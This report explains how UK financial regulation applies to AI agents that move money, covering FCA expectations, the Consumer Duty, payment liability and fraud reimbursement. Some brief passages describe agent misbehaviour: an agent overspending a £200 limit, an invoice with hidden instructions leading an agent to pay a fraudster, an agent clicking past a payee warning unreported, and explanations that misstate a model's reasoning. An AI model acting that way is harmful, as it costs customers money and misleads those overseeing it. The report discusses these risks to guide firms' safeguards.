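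These cases show that the FCA will prosecute individuals over posts that anyone can read. A case about an AI agent would be harder to prove. Investigators would need to know what the agent had told each customer or done for them, and the provider would hold most of those records. The FCA would also face legal questions about AI that no court has answered.

None of these published figures or reports identifies a case against the provider of an AI agent or chatbot. There may still have been some, because the figures do not separate cases by technology and the FCA keeps most investigations private. Wiles (2026) reported in *FCA publishes inaugural Enforcement Watch* that the FCA opened 23 enforcement operations between June and December 2025, including 12 into authorised firms. Only one of those 12 met the test for a public announcement. Unauthorised business is among the FCA's stated priorities.

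AI has so far appeared more often in the FCA's warnings about scams. On the day it published its page on agents, the FCA (2026) said that 33% of UK adults had seen an investment promotion in the past year that they believed used AI. People can't always tell, so this figure measures suspicion more than the number of AI promotions. The FCA has mainly used persuasion with legitimate AI companies. In October, Grice (2026) reported in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* that the FCA was calling on them to do more to protect consumers.

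### Would a large technology company be deterred?

The threat of prosecution alone would probably not deter a large technology company, which can pay for years of litigation and has plausible defences while the law remains unclear. Its executives may also live abroad. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* reports that Mills told the Financial Times the FCA would need greater authority to keep up with AI.

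An agent that handles money can't work entirely from abroad. To pay a British customer's bills by bank transfer, it needs access to a British bank account, and only regulated firms have a right to that access. To buy a fund, it needs an investment platform. Section 27 gives authorised firms a financial reason to refuse business from an unlicensed provider. The FCA already supervises those firms, so it could make an agent much less useful without taking the provider to court.

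App stores are a less reliable source of pressure. They could remove an agent after an FCA warning, but Google runs both an app store and the Gemini models, so it may be reluctant to set a precedent that affects its own products. An agent that works through a website does not need an app store.

Large providers also have to deal with the other DRCF regulators, which have jointly set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court.

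The authority could not impose that fine just because a company lacked an FCA licence. It would have to prove a breach of consumer law, such as misleading customers about what an agent does. But consumer law also bans giving the impression that a product can legally be sold when it cannot, so marketing an unlicensed financial agent as an ordinary app might be a breach.

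## What authorised firms must do when they use AI agents

Unlike unlicensed providers, authorised firms are under the direct supervision of the FCA, which can fine them itself under rules they already have to follow. Albu reports that the FCA considers that firms and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the AI system or a third party supplied it.

If an AI agent that a bank bought from a supplier quotes a customer the wrong fee, the bank is as responsible to the customer and the FCA as if its own engineers had made the mistake. It may recover its losses from the supplier under their contract.

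The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI, so the relevant duties are spread across its existing Handbook. Buzzacott's *The FCA’s approach to AI* points to the chapters on firms' organisation, risk controls, outsourcing, operational resilience and complaints, as well as the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime. For banks, Addleshaw Goddard adds SS1/23, a set of principles for managing model risk.

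### What a firm must understand about its agents

According to Albu, the FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their AI systems have, what risks the systems create, and what controls those risks need in real time and in stress situations. The FCA usually leaves the method to firms, so each firm has to decide what evidence would convince a supervisor.

A firm could show an agent's autonomy by listing the data it can read, the tools it can use, the largest sum it can move and the steps that need a person's approval. It could also place the agent on the Mills review's five-step scale, which Manchanda and Lovegrove's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework* uses to discuss the Consumer Duty.

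An agent may have more autonomy in practice than on paper. If staff approve 998 of every 1,000 proposals and spend four seconds on each, the agent is close to acting alone. The firm could detect this by checking records of approval times and rejections. It could also add some deliberately wrong proposals to the queue and count how many the staff catch.

The risks depend on the task. NatWest was testing agents that investigate and analyse customers' complaints, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The same model could draft internal emails, where a mistake would matter much less. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone argues in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* that insurers need different controls for different uses. A single risk assessment for "AI" would therefore be weaker evidence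 than one that covers a particular task and includes test results for rare cases, missing information and attempts to manipulate the agent.

Real-time controls matter because agents work quickly. If an agent changes 20 accounts a minute and staff notice an error after half an hour, they have 600 accounts to correct. An automatic pause after 50 unusual changes would limit the damage. To test stress situations, the firm could flood the agent with requests, cut off one of its data sources or switch it off on a busy day. A record of how long staff took to regain control would be more convincing than a written plan.

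### Applying the Consumer Duty to an agent

Suppose the bank that holds the saver's £10,000 launches its own agent to move customers' money between accounts at the bank. The Consumer Duty applies from the design of this agent to any compensation for its mistakes.

The bank first has to consider what harm it can foresee. The saver withdrew £2,000 last summer, so a fixed-term account with a high rate could leave them short of cash. The bank could make the agent check past withdrawals and ask the saver before it locks up any money. The bank can also foresee more harm as it gains experience. After 20 customers have complained about the same mistake, it would struggle to argue that the next case was unforeseeable.

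The Duty also requires good faith, which Buzzacott describes as honest, fair and open dealing. A bank would struggle to show good faith if it designed the agent to favour the accounts that earn the bank the most money.

Customers must also have the information they need to make a decision. Before the transfer, the agent should tell the saver the interest rate, how long the account will lock up the money and what an early withdrawal would cost. A summary afterwards would come too late if the saver could not undo the transfer. The bank can test whether customers understand the message. If 60 out of 200 cannot say when they could withdraw their money, the bank needs to rewrite it, even if every word is accurate.

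Support means that the saver can get help and stop the agent without unreasonable difficulty. A bank would struggle to meet this standard if savers could switch the agent on with one tap but had to phone during office hours to switch it off. Linklaters warns that automation can remove the nuance of a conversation with human staff, a particular risk for vulnerable customers, and that AI can build in assumptions that disadvantage certain groups.

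The bank then has to monitor what happens to customers. In July 2026 the FCA published a review of how firms do this, summarised by the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The FCA expects a proportionate approach, and smaller firms can use a few well-chosen indicators if they can show how they identify and address harm. For the savings agent, indicators might include early-withdrawal penalties, reversed transfers and complaints. The number of transfers would measure only the agent's activity.

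The bank can miss harm if it looks only at averages. If the agent serves 50,000 customers and 98% of them do well, 1,000 do not. The bank needs to know whether those 1,000 have something in common, such as poor English or an irregular income.

If the bank finds that it has caused foreseeable harm, it must take appropriate action to put this right, which may include compensation. It should not wait for complaints, because a customer whose agent chose a worse account may never notice. Customers who do complain should normally get a final response within eight weeks, and can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

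### Which executive answers for the agent

An AI agent that collects debts might go unchecked because the executive in charge of lending, the chief operating officer, who runs the technology, and the chief risk officer each assume that another is checking it. Tamara Raoufi of the law firm TLT notes that when AI acts on people's behalf, it becomes harder, and more important, to establish who is responsible.

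Rathi said in June that "accountability for regulated activities and outcomes must remain clear", as quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon (2026). The simplest way to keep it clear is to make one executive accountable for the agent's results and record this in the formal document that sets out that executive's responsibilities. Other executives can be accountable for parts of the work, such as security.

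A mistake by the agent does not automatically make the executive liable. Under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act, the FCA must show that the firm broke a requirement, that the executive was responsible for the activity, and that the executive did less to prevent the breach than one could reasonably expect of someone in that position.

Reasonable steps are hardest to define when the AI keeps changing. A supplier that updates its model every four weeks produces 13 versions a year. An executive who approved the agent in January after one round of tests would have a weak defence if an update in June made it misread customers' incomes. The executive cannot personally test every version, but can make sure that the firm has a process for catching bad updates. For example, the firm could:

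- negotiate advance notice of updates and the right to stay on the old version for a while;
- run the same set of test cases on each new version, with pass marks that it fixed in advance;
- give the new version to 5% of customers first;
- keep the means to return to the old version;
- tell the executive whenever someone approves a version that failed a test.

Some suppliers may refuse to give notice of new versions or keep old ones available. The firm could then require staff to approve each of the agent's actions until it has tested the new version. This would slow the service, but the executive would have a much better answer if the FCA asked what they had done. The FCA would still judge each case on its facts, so no process guarantees that an executive has done enough.

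### Depending on a few suppliers

Under the FCA's outsourcing rules, a firm remains responsible for an important function that it hands to a supplier. The firm has to choose the supplier carefully, supervise its work and be able to end the arrangement without harming customers. These rules suit a call centre better than a language model. A bank can listen to a call centre's calls and ask it to retrain its staff, but the bank has much less influence over a model that the developer sells to thousands of other companies.

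The operational resilience rules apply to banks, insurers, payment firms and some other large firms. A firm must identify its important services and set a limit on tolerable disruption to each one. It then maps what each service depends on and tests whether it could stay within the limit during a severe but plausible failure.

For example, a bank's agent might handle 1,000 requests a day from customers locked out of their accounts. If the model's supplier has a two-day outage and staff can handle only 400 requests a day, 1,200 requests will be waiting when the outage ends. A second model could take over, but the bank would need to test it beforehand because it may respond differently to the same instructions. The second model would not help if it ran on the same cloud service as the first and that service had failed.

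Switching suppliers permanently can be harder. The DRCF's paper on agents warned of "vendor lock", where a company cannot easily change supplier, according to Financial Institutions News. Buzzacott's *AI in asset management* reports that in March 2026 the FCA also identified investment firms' reliance on third-party providers as a source of concentration risk.

The FCA asked firms how the most advanced AI models affect their cybersecurity. A&O Shearman reports that one theme of the replies was that AI finds weaknesses in software faster than firms can respond. The firms also said human oversight remained critical, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The FCA published these findings without creating new rules or expectations, but the findings matter for agents because an attacker who takes over an agent may gain access to every system it can use.

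According to Charltons Quantum, Rathi has told firms to manage their dependence on third parties better and to prepare for more scrutiny under the critical third parties regime. Two of the four designated companies, Google and Microsoft, develop AI models and run cloud services, but OpenAI and Anthropic are outside the regime.

The designated companies also sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services. The regulators may therefore oversee the cloud service that runs a bank's agent but have no such power over the developer that trained the model and decides when to replace it. Even if the developer were designated, the bank would still be responsible, because the regime places duties on suppliers without removing those of the firms they serve.

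### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

The FCA gathered some of its examples through the AI Input Zone, an online survey about good and poor uses of AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). In June, Alex Smith, the FCA's head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, said the regulator was talking to firms about governance, model testing, customer outcomes and explainability (FOW, 2026).

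The examples that the FCA published in October cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations.

The FCA warned about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). For example, a bank would clearly be relying too much on a provider if it chose an agent because of the supplier's own test scores, without trying it on the bank's products and customers. The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits (O'Hanlon, 2026). A firm could, for instance, ban an agent from moving more than £500 without approval. An instruction to "act in the customer's interests"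 would be too vague.

In feedback on how firms treat vulnerable customers, the FCA praised an AI tool that checked call recordings for signs of vulnerability, according to Linklaters. A tool like this carries less risk than an agent that deals with vulnerable customers on its own, because it can direct staff to people who may need help. It could still miss someone, so a firm should not assume that everyone the tool doesn't flag is safe.

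Firms could also apply some of the FCA's findings on AI and cyber resilience to agents. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, firms should consider whether their use of AI has a clear owner, suitable guardrails, access to the right information and specialist review, and they must be able to understand and act on what an AI model finds. For example, a team that can investigate 50 alerts a day would get little use from an agent that raises 500.

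David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said the October paper did little to clarify what the FCA expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). The article described an accountability gap for senior managers. The FCA met the Treasury Committee's deadline for guidance on accountability, but Rundle's criticism suggests that executives may still not know how much checking is enough.

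### A lender's agent for customers in arrears

Repayment plans are a hard test for an agent because a bad plan can take money that a customer needs for food or rent. PwC lists debt resolution among the uses of AI that firms were testing with the FCA in December 2025. The FCA's technical partner, Advai, also worked with the firms on these tests, according to MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative*.

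In a hypothetical case, a lender uses a model bought from a supplier to agree repayment plans by text chat. One customer owes £4,000, normally pays £180 a month and has missed two payments. She has £90 a month left after rent, food and other essentials.

The FCA's consumer credit rules require lenders to show forbearance to customers in arrears, for example by accepting lower payments or suspending interest. If the lender told the agent to recover as much money as possible, it might get the customer to promise £180 a month, which she could not pay. The lender should instead tell it to find a plan she can afford, and set limits such as these:

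| The agent can do this alone | Staff must approve this | The agent must never do this |
|---|---|---|
| Accept lower payments for up to six months | Agree a longer plan | Ask for more than the customer has left after essentials |
| Suspend interest and fees during the plan | Write off part of the debt | Threaten court action |
| Give details of free debt advice | Replace a plan that has already failed | Take a payment that the customer has not confirmed |

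The model may not follow a written instruction, so the lender should enforce these limits with ordinary software between the model and the loan system. If the agent proposes £60 a month for six months, the software checks that the amount is below £90 and that the plan is short enough, then records it. If the agent proposes £120, the software rejects the plan, even if the customer has already agreed to it.

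This check is reliable only if the customer's budget is accurate. If she forgot to include £40 a month for council tax, she really has £50 left, and a £60 plan would pass the check but be unaffordable. The agent should therefore ask about bills that people often forget.

Some customers need a person, whatever their budget looks like. The agent should hand over anyone who:

- asks for a human or disputes the debt;
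- mentions serious illness, bereavement, abuse or thoughts of suicide;
- has nothing left after essentials;
- already has a debt adviser.

When an AI agent hands a customer over to staff, they should receive the conversation so that the customer does not have to repeat it. It is better to hand over too many customers than too few, since an unnecessary handover takes only a few minutes. Data protection law also gives people the right to contest some significant decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, and to ask for a person to intervene.

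The lender needs enough staff to handle the cases the agent passes on. If 1,000 customers a day use the agent and 15% of them need a person, staff receive 150 cases a day. Ten people who can each handle 12 would complete 120, so the queue would grow by 30 a day and reach 300 after ten working days, including some of the most vulnerable customers. The lender should decide in advance when to bring in more staff or limit the number of new chats.

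For each case, the lender should keep the conversation, the budget, every plan the agent proposed, the results of the software's checks and the model version. It should also record why the agent handed a customer over. It should not rely on the agent's explanation of a decision, because a language model can produce a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

Before launch, the lender could test the agent on simulated customers, including some who are confused or try to trick it. If the agent makes no serious mistakes in 3,000 independent tests, the lender can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about one in 1,000. At 1,000 conversations a day, that could still mean about one serious mistake a day. Real customers may also behave in ways the simulated ones did not.

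After launch, the lender could compare the agent's plans with those that staff arrange for similar customers. Comparing all customers would be misleading, because staff get the harder cases. If 30% of the agent's plans fail within three months, compared with 20% of staff's, the agent may be setting payments too high.

Good records also make it easier to correct mistakes. Suppose an update on 3 March makes the agent count child benefit twice, and the lender returns to the old version on 17 March. The lender can use its records to find every plan the faulty version agreed, correct the payments, refund any charges and fix customers' credit files. Without a record of the model's version, it would have to check far more plans or wait for complaints from people who may not know anything went wrong.

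### Can a firm answer for a model it cannot inspect?

Many firms object that they cannot inspect the models they buy, which is consistent with the limited knowledge they reported in the October survey. A developer may refuse to disclose its training data or test results, and a small lender has little power to insist. TheCityUK wanted clarity on, among other things, how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply when a service depends on several companies. UK Finance (2025) wanted any expectations for agents to be proportionate and to target "specific points of genuine uncertainty".

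Under the FCA's approach, a firm remains responsible for a system it buys. This is reasonable, because a firm can learn a lot about an agent's autonomy, risks and controls without seeing inside the model. The lender can reject a payment of £120 without knowing how the model works. It can also delay the launch or decide not to use the agent. If responsibility passed to the supplier, the lender would have less reason to test the agent, and customers might have to pursue a company that the FCA does not regulate.

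The answer works less well for faults that a firm's own tests are unlikely to find, such as a slight bias against one group of customers. If 50 lenders use the same model, each has to look for the same fault with less information than the developer has. It would be more efficient for the developer to share its results, or for the FCA to test the model once, perhaps in the expanded AI Lab that Mills recommended.

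### The FCA's own agents

Law360 reports that the FCA's plan to become an "agentic regulator" includes using AI to analyse what firms are doing. LawFuel links this plan to a speech by Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, which the FCA published with its examples on 19 October (*Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, 2026).

On the same day, EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reported that the FCA was incorporating six of Mills's seven recommendations into its existing work and planned to test how firms use AI. In its July response, the FCA had not accepted any individual recommendation.

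Faster supervision could help customers. If lenders sent the FCA monthly data on repayment plans, an agent could detect within weeks that one lender's plans failed twice as often as its competitors'. But that lender might have customers with more serious debts, so a supervisor would need to investigate before acting.

False alarms could also take up much of the FCA's time. It regulates nearly 45,000 firms, so if its agents checked every firm once a month and wrongly flagged 1% of them, supervisors would have about 450 false alarms a month to investigate. The human approval that Mills recommended would be a real check only if supervisors had time to examine the evidence in each case.

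## What firms must decide when a customer's agent contacts them

A firm that wants to block customers' AI agents, as several large banks did in autumn 2026, needs a way to spot them. A firm that lets agents in has more to decide. According to Albu, the FCA's November page asks authorised firms to work out:

- how to establish that they are dealing with an agent;
- what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do;
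- how the customer can get support if something goes wrong;
- whether to accept a payment that an agent has ordered, or one from a digital wallet that an agent controls;
- what liabilities they could take on by accepting.

### Proving who the agent is and what it may do

The UK has no official way to identify an agent. Mills points out that the law does not define an agent's identity or require anyone to verify it, and that no register lists the companies that run agents. A firm that receives a loan application from an agent therefore cannot tell whether the agent is genuine or an impersonator.

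Signs of an agent, such as unusual speed, are unreliable because a customer who uses a password manager or a screen reader can also look like software. A bank that blocks suspected agents may therefore shut out some disabled customers.

A digital signature is more reliable. The agent's provider keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the firm checks the signature with the public one. A fraudster without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature, and any change to a signed request makes the check fail.

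The signature shows which provider's agent sent the request, but not that the customer agreed to it. To show the customer's agreement, the firm needs a mandate like the one Mills proposed, which the customer could sign with a key stored on their phone. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) argues that consent must be expressed as limits a system can apply, such as a maximum amount, approved payees, an end date and circumstances in which the agent must ask again.

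The saver's old bank could check automatically that a £10,000 transfer is going to an account in the saver's own name and that the saver has not cancelled the mandate. It could not check in the same way whether the transfer follows an instruction such as "find me a better account". Even a precise mandate does not show that the agent chose well.

Mills found no standard way for people in the UK to delegate a range of financial actions to an agent. Open banking requires a person to click "approve", which does not suit an agent that acts days or weeks later. The framework the FCA announced in October is meant to cover both identity and delegated authority. In the meantime, firms can use checklists such as "know your agent", which Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, co-wrote. That checklist also covers what records exist of the agent's actions and who is liable.

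A customer whose agent keeps making wrong payments may call the bank first, and staff can help only if they can see which payments the agent made. They also need a way to cut off the agent without freezing the customer's card. Under the Consumer Duty, a bank would struggle to justify sending the customer to the agent's provider when it could stop the payments itself.

### What the payment companies have built

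Payment and technology companies have been writing their own standards for agents.

| Scheme | Launched | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay | April 2025 | Gives an agent a token to use in place of the card number, within limits the customer sets |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | April 2025 | Offers similar tokens and spending controls |
| Agent Payments Protocol (Google) | September 2025 | Records the customer's instructions and the purchase in signed mandates |
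| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | September 2025 | Sets out how an agent and a shop exchange an order and payment details |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | October 2025 | Lets an agent sign its requests so that shops can distinguish it from other bots |
| Visa Agentic Ready | March 2026 | Prepares for agent payments, with the UK and the rest of Europe in the first phase |
| Machine Payments Protocol (Stripe) | March 2026 | Lets software make payments over the web by itself |

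The details of the two 2026 launches come from The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. In China, Alipay's system processed 120 million payments made by agents in one week in February 2026, according to Mills. That figure does not show how many were mistakes.

Tokens can prevent some disputes. If the card network or the bank enforces a £200 limit, a £600 payment fails, but it may go through if the limit exists only in the app's instructions to its model.

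Mills is mainly concerned that these standards do not work together. An agent's permission might stay active on one platform after the customer cancels it on another, and small firms may have to support several schemes. Each scheme also has its own liability rules, which can divide a loss between banks and shops but cannot remove a customer's legal right to a refund.

### How strong customer authentication limits agents

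The Payment Services Regulations 2017 require strong customer authentication when someone logs in to a payment account online or orders an electronic payment, with some exemptions. This check uses two factors of different kinds, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, it must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, so a customer who approves £90 for an electricity company has not approved £95, or £90 for anybody else.

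This means the customer cannot authenticate a purchase before the agent has chosen it. Exemptions cover some small payments, payments to payees the customer has listed as trusted, and repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. A shop can also charge a card under an earlier agreement, as it does for a subscription. None of these suits an agent that is free to compare shops and prices, so it will usually have to ask the customer to approve a large purchase.

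An agent might not have to stop for the customer to authenticate if it has their password and can read one-time codes in their text messages. The bank would then record two authentication factors, although software supplied both. Whether this counts as the customer's own authentication is unsettled. A fingerprint check on the customer's phone would be harder for the agent to get past.

The government has committed to start revoking the authentication requirements in the Regulations so that the FCA can make rules based on outcomes. HM Treasury says the current technical standards have reduced fraud but also made payments burdensome. In a joint response, the FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which is being merged into the FCA, say that the FCA will be able to put parts of the existing standards into its own rules and guidance.

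The FCA has also said that it will consider whether agent payments need new or different regulation. Payment Expert (2026) took this to mean that the FCA may rewrite its payment rules for agents, and called it the regulator's most concrete commitment on the subject so far. The FCA has not committed to changing the rules, and the existing checks apply until any new rules replace them.

Rules based on outcomes might let a bank accept a signed mandate with a £200 limit as authentication for later purchases. They would also give each bank more discretion over what proof to accept, so the same agent might work at one bank and fail at another.

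### Who bears the loss under the payment rules

In payment law, a payment is "authorised" if the payer has consented to it, regardless of whether the companies involved are authorised firms. The customer must consent in the way they have agreed with their bank, and can consent in advance to a series of payments. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the defence and security think tank RUSI, notes that a person therefore need not approve every transaction.

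If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. A record that someone used the customer's card or login is not necessarily enough to prove consent.

The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after learning of the payment, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud. The customer has to report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. If someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login, the bank can make the customer cover up to £35 of the loss, unless the customer could not have detected the problem before the payment.

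Customers bear the whole loss if they acted fraudulently. They usually also bear it if, intentionally or through gross negligence, they broke the terms for using the card or account or failed to protect their security details. The FCA interprets gross negligence as a very significant degree of carelessness, and the bank has to provide evidence of it.

If a payment initiation provider ordered the payment, the customer still gets the refund from the bank. The bank can then recover the money from the provider if the provider was responsible. Addleshaw Goddard expects these providers to remain responsible for what their systems do, but says it is unclear who has "initiated" a payment when an agent acts autonomously.

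### A £200 limit and a £600 payment

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a vacuum cleaner for up to £200, and the agent spends £600 using the customer's debit card. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons thinks the core issue with agents' payments is deciding when an agent has exceeded the payer's authority, whether because it made something up or because of how it pursued its goal.

**If the payment counts as authorised,** the customer has no right to a refund for an unauthorised payment. The bank's argument that the customer authorised it would be strongest if the customer had tapped "approve" on a message showing £600, even without reading it. The argument would be weaker if the customer had agreed with the bank that the agent could spend £1,000 a month but had told only the agent about the £200 limit, though the bank could say it never knew about that limit. No UK court or regulator has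 settled whether such a limit restricts the consent the customer gave the bank.

The easiest solution may be to return the vacuum cleaner, since customers can usually cancel online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery. If the agent had booked a non-refundable hotel room instead, the customer might have to claim the extra £400 from the agent's provider, for example by arguing that the provider had failed to use reasonable care.

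A less familiar rule may also let customers get a refund for a payment they authorised, if it went through the seller, as card payments do. The customer must not have agreed to an exact amount, the bill must have been higher than they could reasonably have expected, and they must ask within eight weeks. An instruction to spend "up to £200" fits this rule quite well, but it is untested whether a customer's instructions to an agent determine what they could reasonably have expected. The rule would not help someone who had approved exactly £600.

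**If the payment was not authorised,** the bank must refund it. The customer's case would be strongest if the bank had accepted a mandate with a £200 limit and then failed to enforce it. The refund would probably be the full £600, because the Regulations treat the payment as one transaction. The customer could not expect to keep the vacuum cleaner as well. The bank would struggle to justify deducting £35, since nobody had lost or stolen the card.

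**If the customer shared a password,** they have not necessarily consented to whatever the agent buys with it. But if the payment was unauthorised, the bank could argue that the customer should bear the full £600 because they deliberately broke the account's terms. The customer might reply that using a well-known company's app is not gross negligence, but that would not fully answer the bank's argument, because an intentional breach is enough to make the customer liable.

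Two exceptions could still protect a customer who had not acted fraudulently. The customer bears none of the loss if the bank should have required strong customer authentication and did not, for example by wrongly accepting only a password. The customer also bears none of it if the agent used the card or login for most kinds of online purchase. This second exception seems to cover the vacuum cleaner purchase, but not a transfer to a friend. How these exceptions apply to agents with shared passwords is also unsettled.

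US banks are taking a stricter approach. Beliūnas (2026) reported in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that Wells Fargo would treat an agent's actions as the customer's own from 24 November. A UK bank could write a similar term, but the term could not take away a consumer's rights under the Regulations. The bank might still argue that the term helps define what the customer consented to.

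The type of card also matters, because a credit card lender shares the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract if the item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000. That would help if the £600 vacuum cleaner were faulty, but not if the only problem were that the agent had overspent. Which? warned in its response to the Mills Review that AI intermediaries could undermine this protection by breaking the link between customer, lender and seller. This might happen if the agent's provider bought the vacuum cleaner and resold it to the customer.

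Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* says there is no specific guidance on who is liable when an agent orders too much, pays the wrong merchant or misunderstands an instruction. Ashfords thinks it would not work to make either customers or providers bear all the losses. Few customers would trust agents if they had to cover every payment an agent was technically able to make, and useful products might become uneconomic if providers had to pay for every unexpected result.

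### When an agent pays a fraudster

Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which fraudsters trick customers into sending them money. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses for bank transfers within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The firms that sent and received the money each pay half. They can deduct up to £100, and can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, but they can do neither if a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves.

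The scheme does not cover card payments, transfers abroad or ordinary disputes with a seller. The £600 vacuum cleaner would fall outside it because the customer paid by card and there was no fraud.

It is unclear whether the reimbursement scheme applies when a fraudster tricks the agent instead of the customer. RUSI gives the example of a small business that lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. The bank can say that the business authorised the payment by giving the agent this job. But the scheme covers cases where a fraudster deceives "a consumer", and in this example the fraudster deceived software.

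RUSI concludes that such payments fall into a grey area between the two sets of protections. The business could reasonably argue that the payment was unauthorised, because it had agreed to pay its suppliers, not a stranger. It could also reasonably argue that the fraudster deceived it through the agent it relied on. The first argument is stronger if the agent had permission to pay only existing suppliers at bank details that the business had checked. No court or regulator has settled which argument is right.

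Whether the scheme covers a customer could depend on who completes the purchase. RUSI reports that after the shoe shop Russell & Bromley closed its website, fraudsters set up copies, and ChatGPT included some of them in its answers to shoppers. Someone who followed such a link and paid by bank transfer would have been deceived personally, so the scheme could cover them. If an agent found the site and paid, the customer's claim would be less certain.

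A bank may warn a customer before sending money if the name on the account does not match the payee, but an agent might click past the warning without telling anyone. Which? thinks that the standard of caution the scheme expects from customers could become obsolete if agents act for them. HM Treasury says that banks can delay some payments for up to 72 hours if they suspect this kind of fraud and need to contact the customer. If an agent ordered the payment, the bank should contact the customer in a way that the agent cannot intercept.

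If an agent gives the wrong account number and there is no fraud, a bank that follows the instruction is generally not liable, but it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

### Accepting or refusing the payment

A firm that accepts an agent's payments takes on some of this uncertainty, but it can limit the cost. For example, a bank could accept orders only from agents whose signatures it can verify, and ask the customer to confirm any payment over £200. If it handled 10,000 payments a day without confirmation and had to refund one in every 1,000, refunds would cost at most £2,000 a day. A bank has less freedom to refuse a payment that comes through a licensed payment initiation provider, because these providers have a legal right of access.

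A lender that receives £300 from a wallet controlled by an agent needs to know which borrower's debt the payment is for. Anti-money-laundering rules may also require the lender to check where the money came from. The lender must also decide where to send a refund, because if the money goes back to the wallet, the agent might spend it before the customer notices.

Firms can settle some questions in advance by contract. Ashfords warns that the AI provider, the wallet company, the bank and the shop may each describe themselves as a limited technical intermediary, so that every contract assigns responsibility to somebody else. It recommends that they agree who checks the mandate, who watches for suspicious behaviour and how they will share losses.

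They also need to keep a record of the customer's instruction, the limits in force, the information the agent used and any warnings it received. Without this record, a customer and a bank that disagree about a £200 limit may be unable to establish what the customer said. The record would contain sensitive details about people's spending, so the companies would have to protect it and limit what they keep.

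### The FCA's advice to consumers

The FCA has published separate guidance for people who use agents. According to Business Quarter, the guidance describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction or letting the agent act within preset limits. It also encourages them to find out what protection they have if a transaction goes wrong and to think about what personal and financial information they share.

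Approving each payment gives the customer a chance to notice, for example, that a vacuum cleaner costs £600. But it makes it harder for the customer to claim later that the payment was unauthorised. Approval works best for occasional large purchases, because someone who gets 30 requests a week may start to approve them without looking.

Preset limits need less attention, but they protect the customer only if the agent cannot ignore them. A simple precaution is to give the agent access only to a separate account or wallet containing £200.

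The FCA's earlier *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* covered research, not payments. The advice was to check the AI's sources and make the final decision yourself. That is sensible for a chatbot, but someone who uses an agent with preset limits has chosen not to make each decision, so for them the limits matter more.

### Complaints and compensation

A customer who cannot get a refund should first complain to the bank or payment firm. For complaints about payments, firms normally have 15 business days to give a final response, or 35 in exceptional cases. If the customer is still unhappy, they can take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, usually within six months of that response. Very small businesses can use the service too.

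The ombudsman takes the law into account but decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. If the customer accepts the decision, the firm must follow it. The ombudsman could therefore decide a dispute over an agent's £600 payment before any court has settled the law, though the decision would not bind the courts.

The ombudsman can generally consider complaints only about firms that the FCA regulates. If the agent's provider has no licence, the customer can complain to the ombudsman about how the bank handled the payment, but not about the agent's mistake. For the mistake, they would have to rely on their contract with the provider and general consumer law, and might need to go to court.

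The Financial Services Compensation Scheme pays customers when an authorised firm fails and cannot return their money or meet their claims. It protects deposits of up to £120,000 per person at each bank, so it would cover the saver's £10,000 if an agent moved the money to a UK bank that later collapsed. It would not compensate the saver if the agent chose a poor interest rate or sent the money to a fraudster.

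The scheme also does not cover the failure of an e-money firm. If a customer keeps £200 in an agent's e-money wallet, the issuer must safeguard the money, usually by keeping it separate from its own funds. If the issuer failed, the customer might have to wait for the money and could lose part of it to the cost of returning it.
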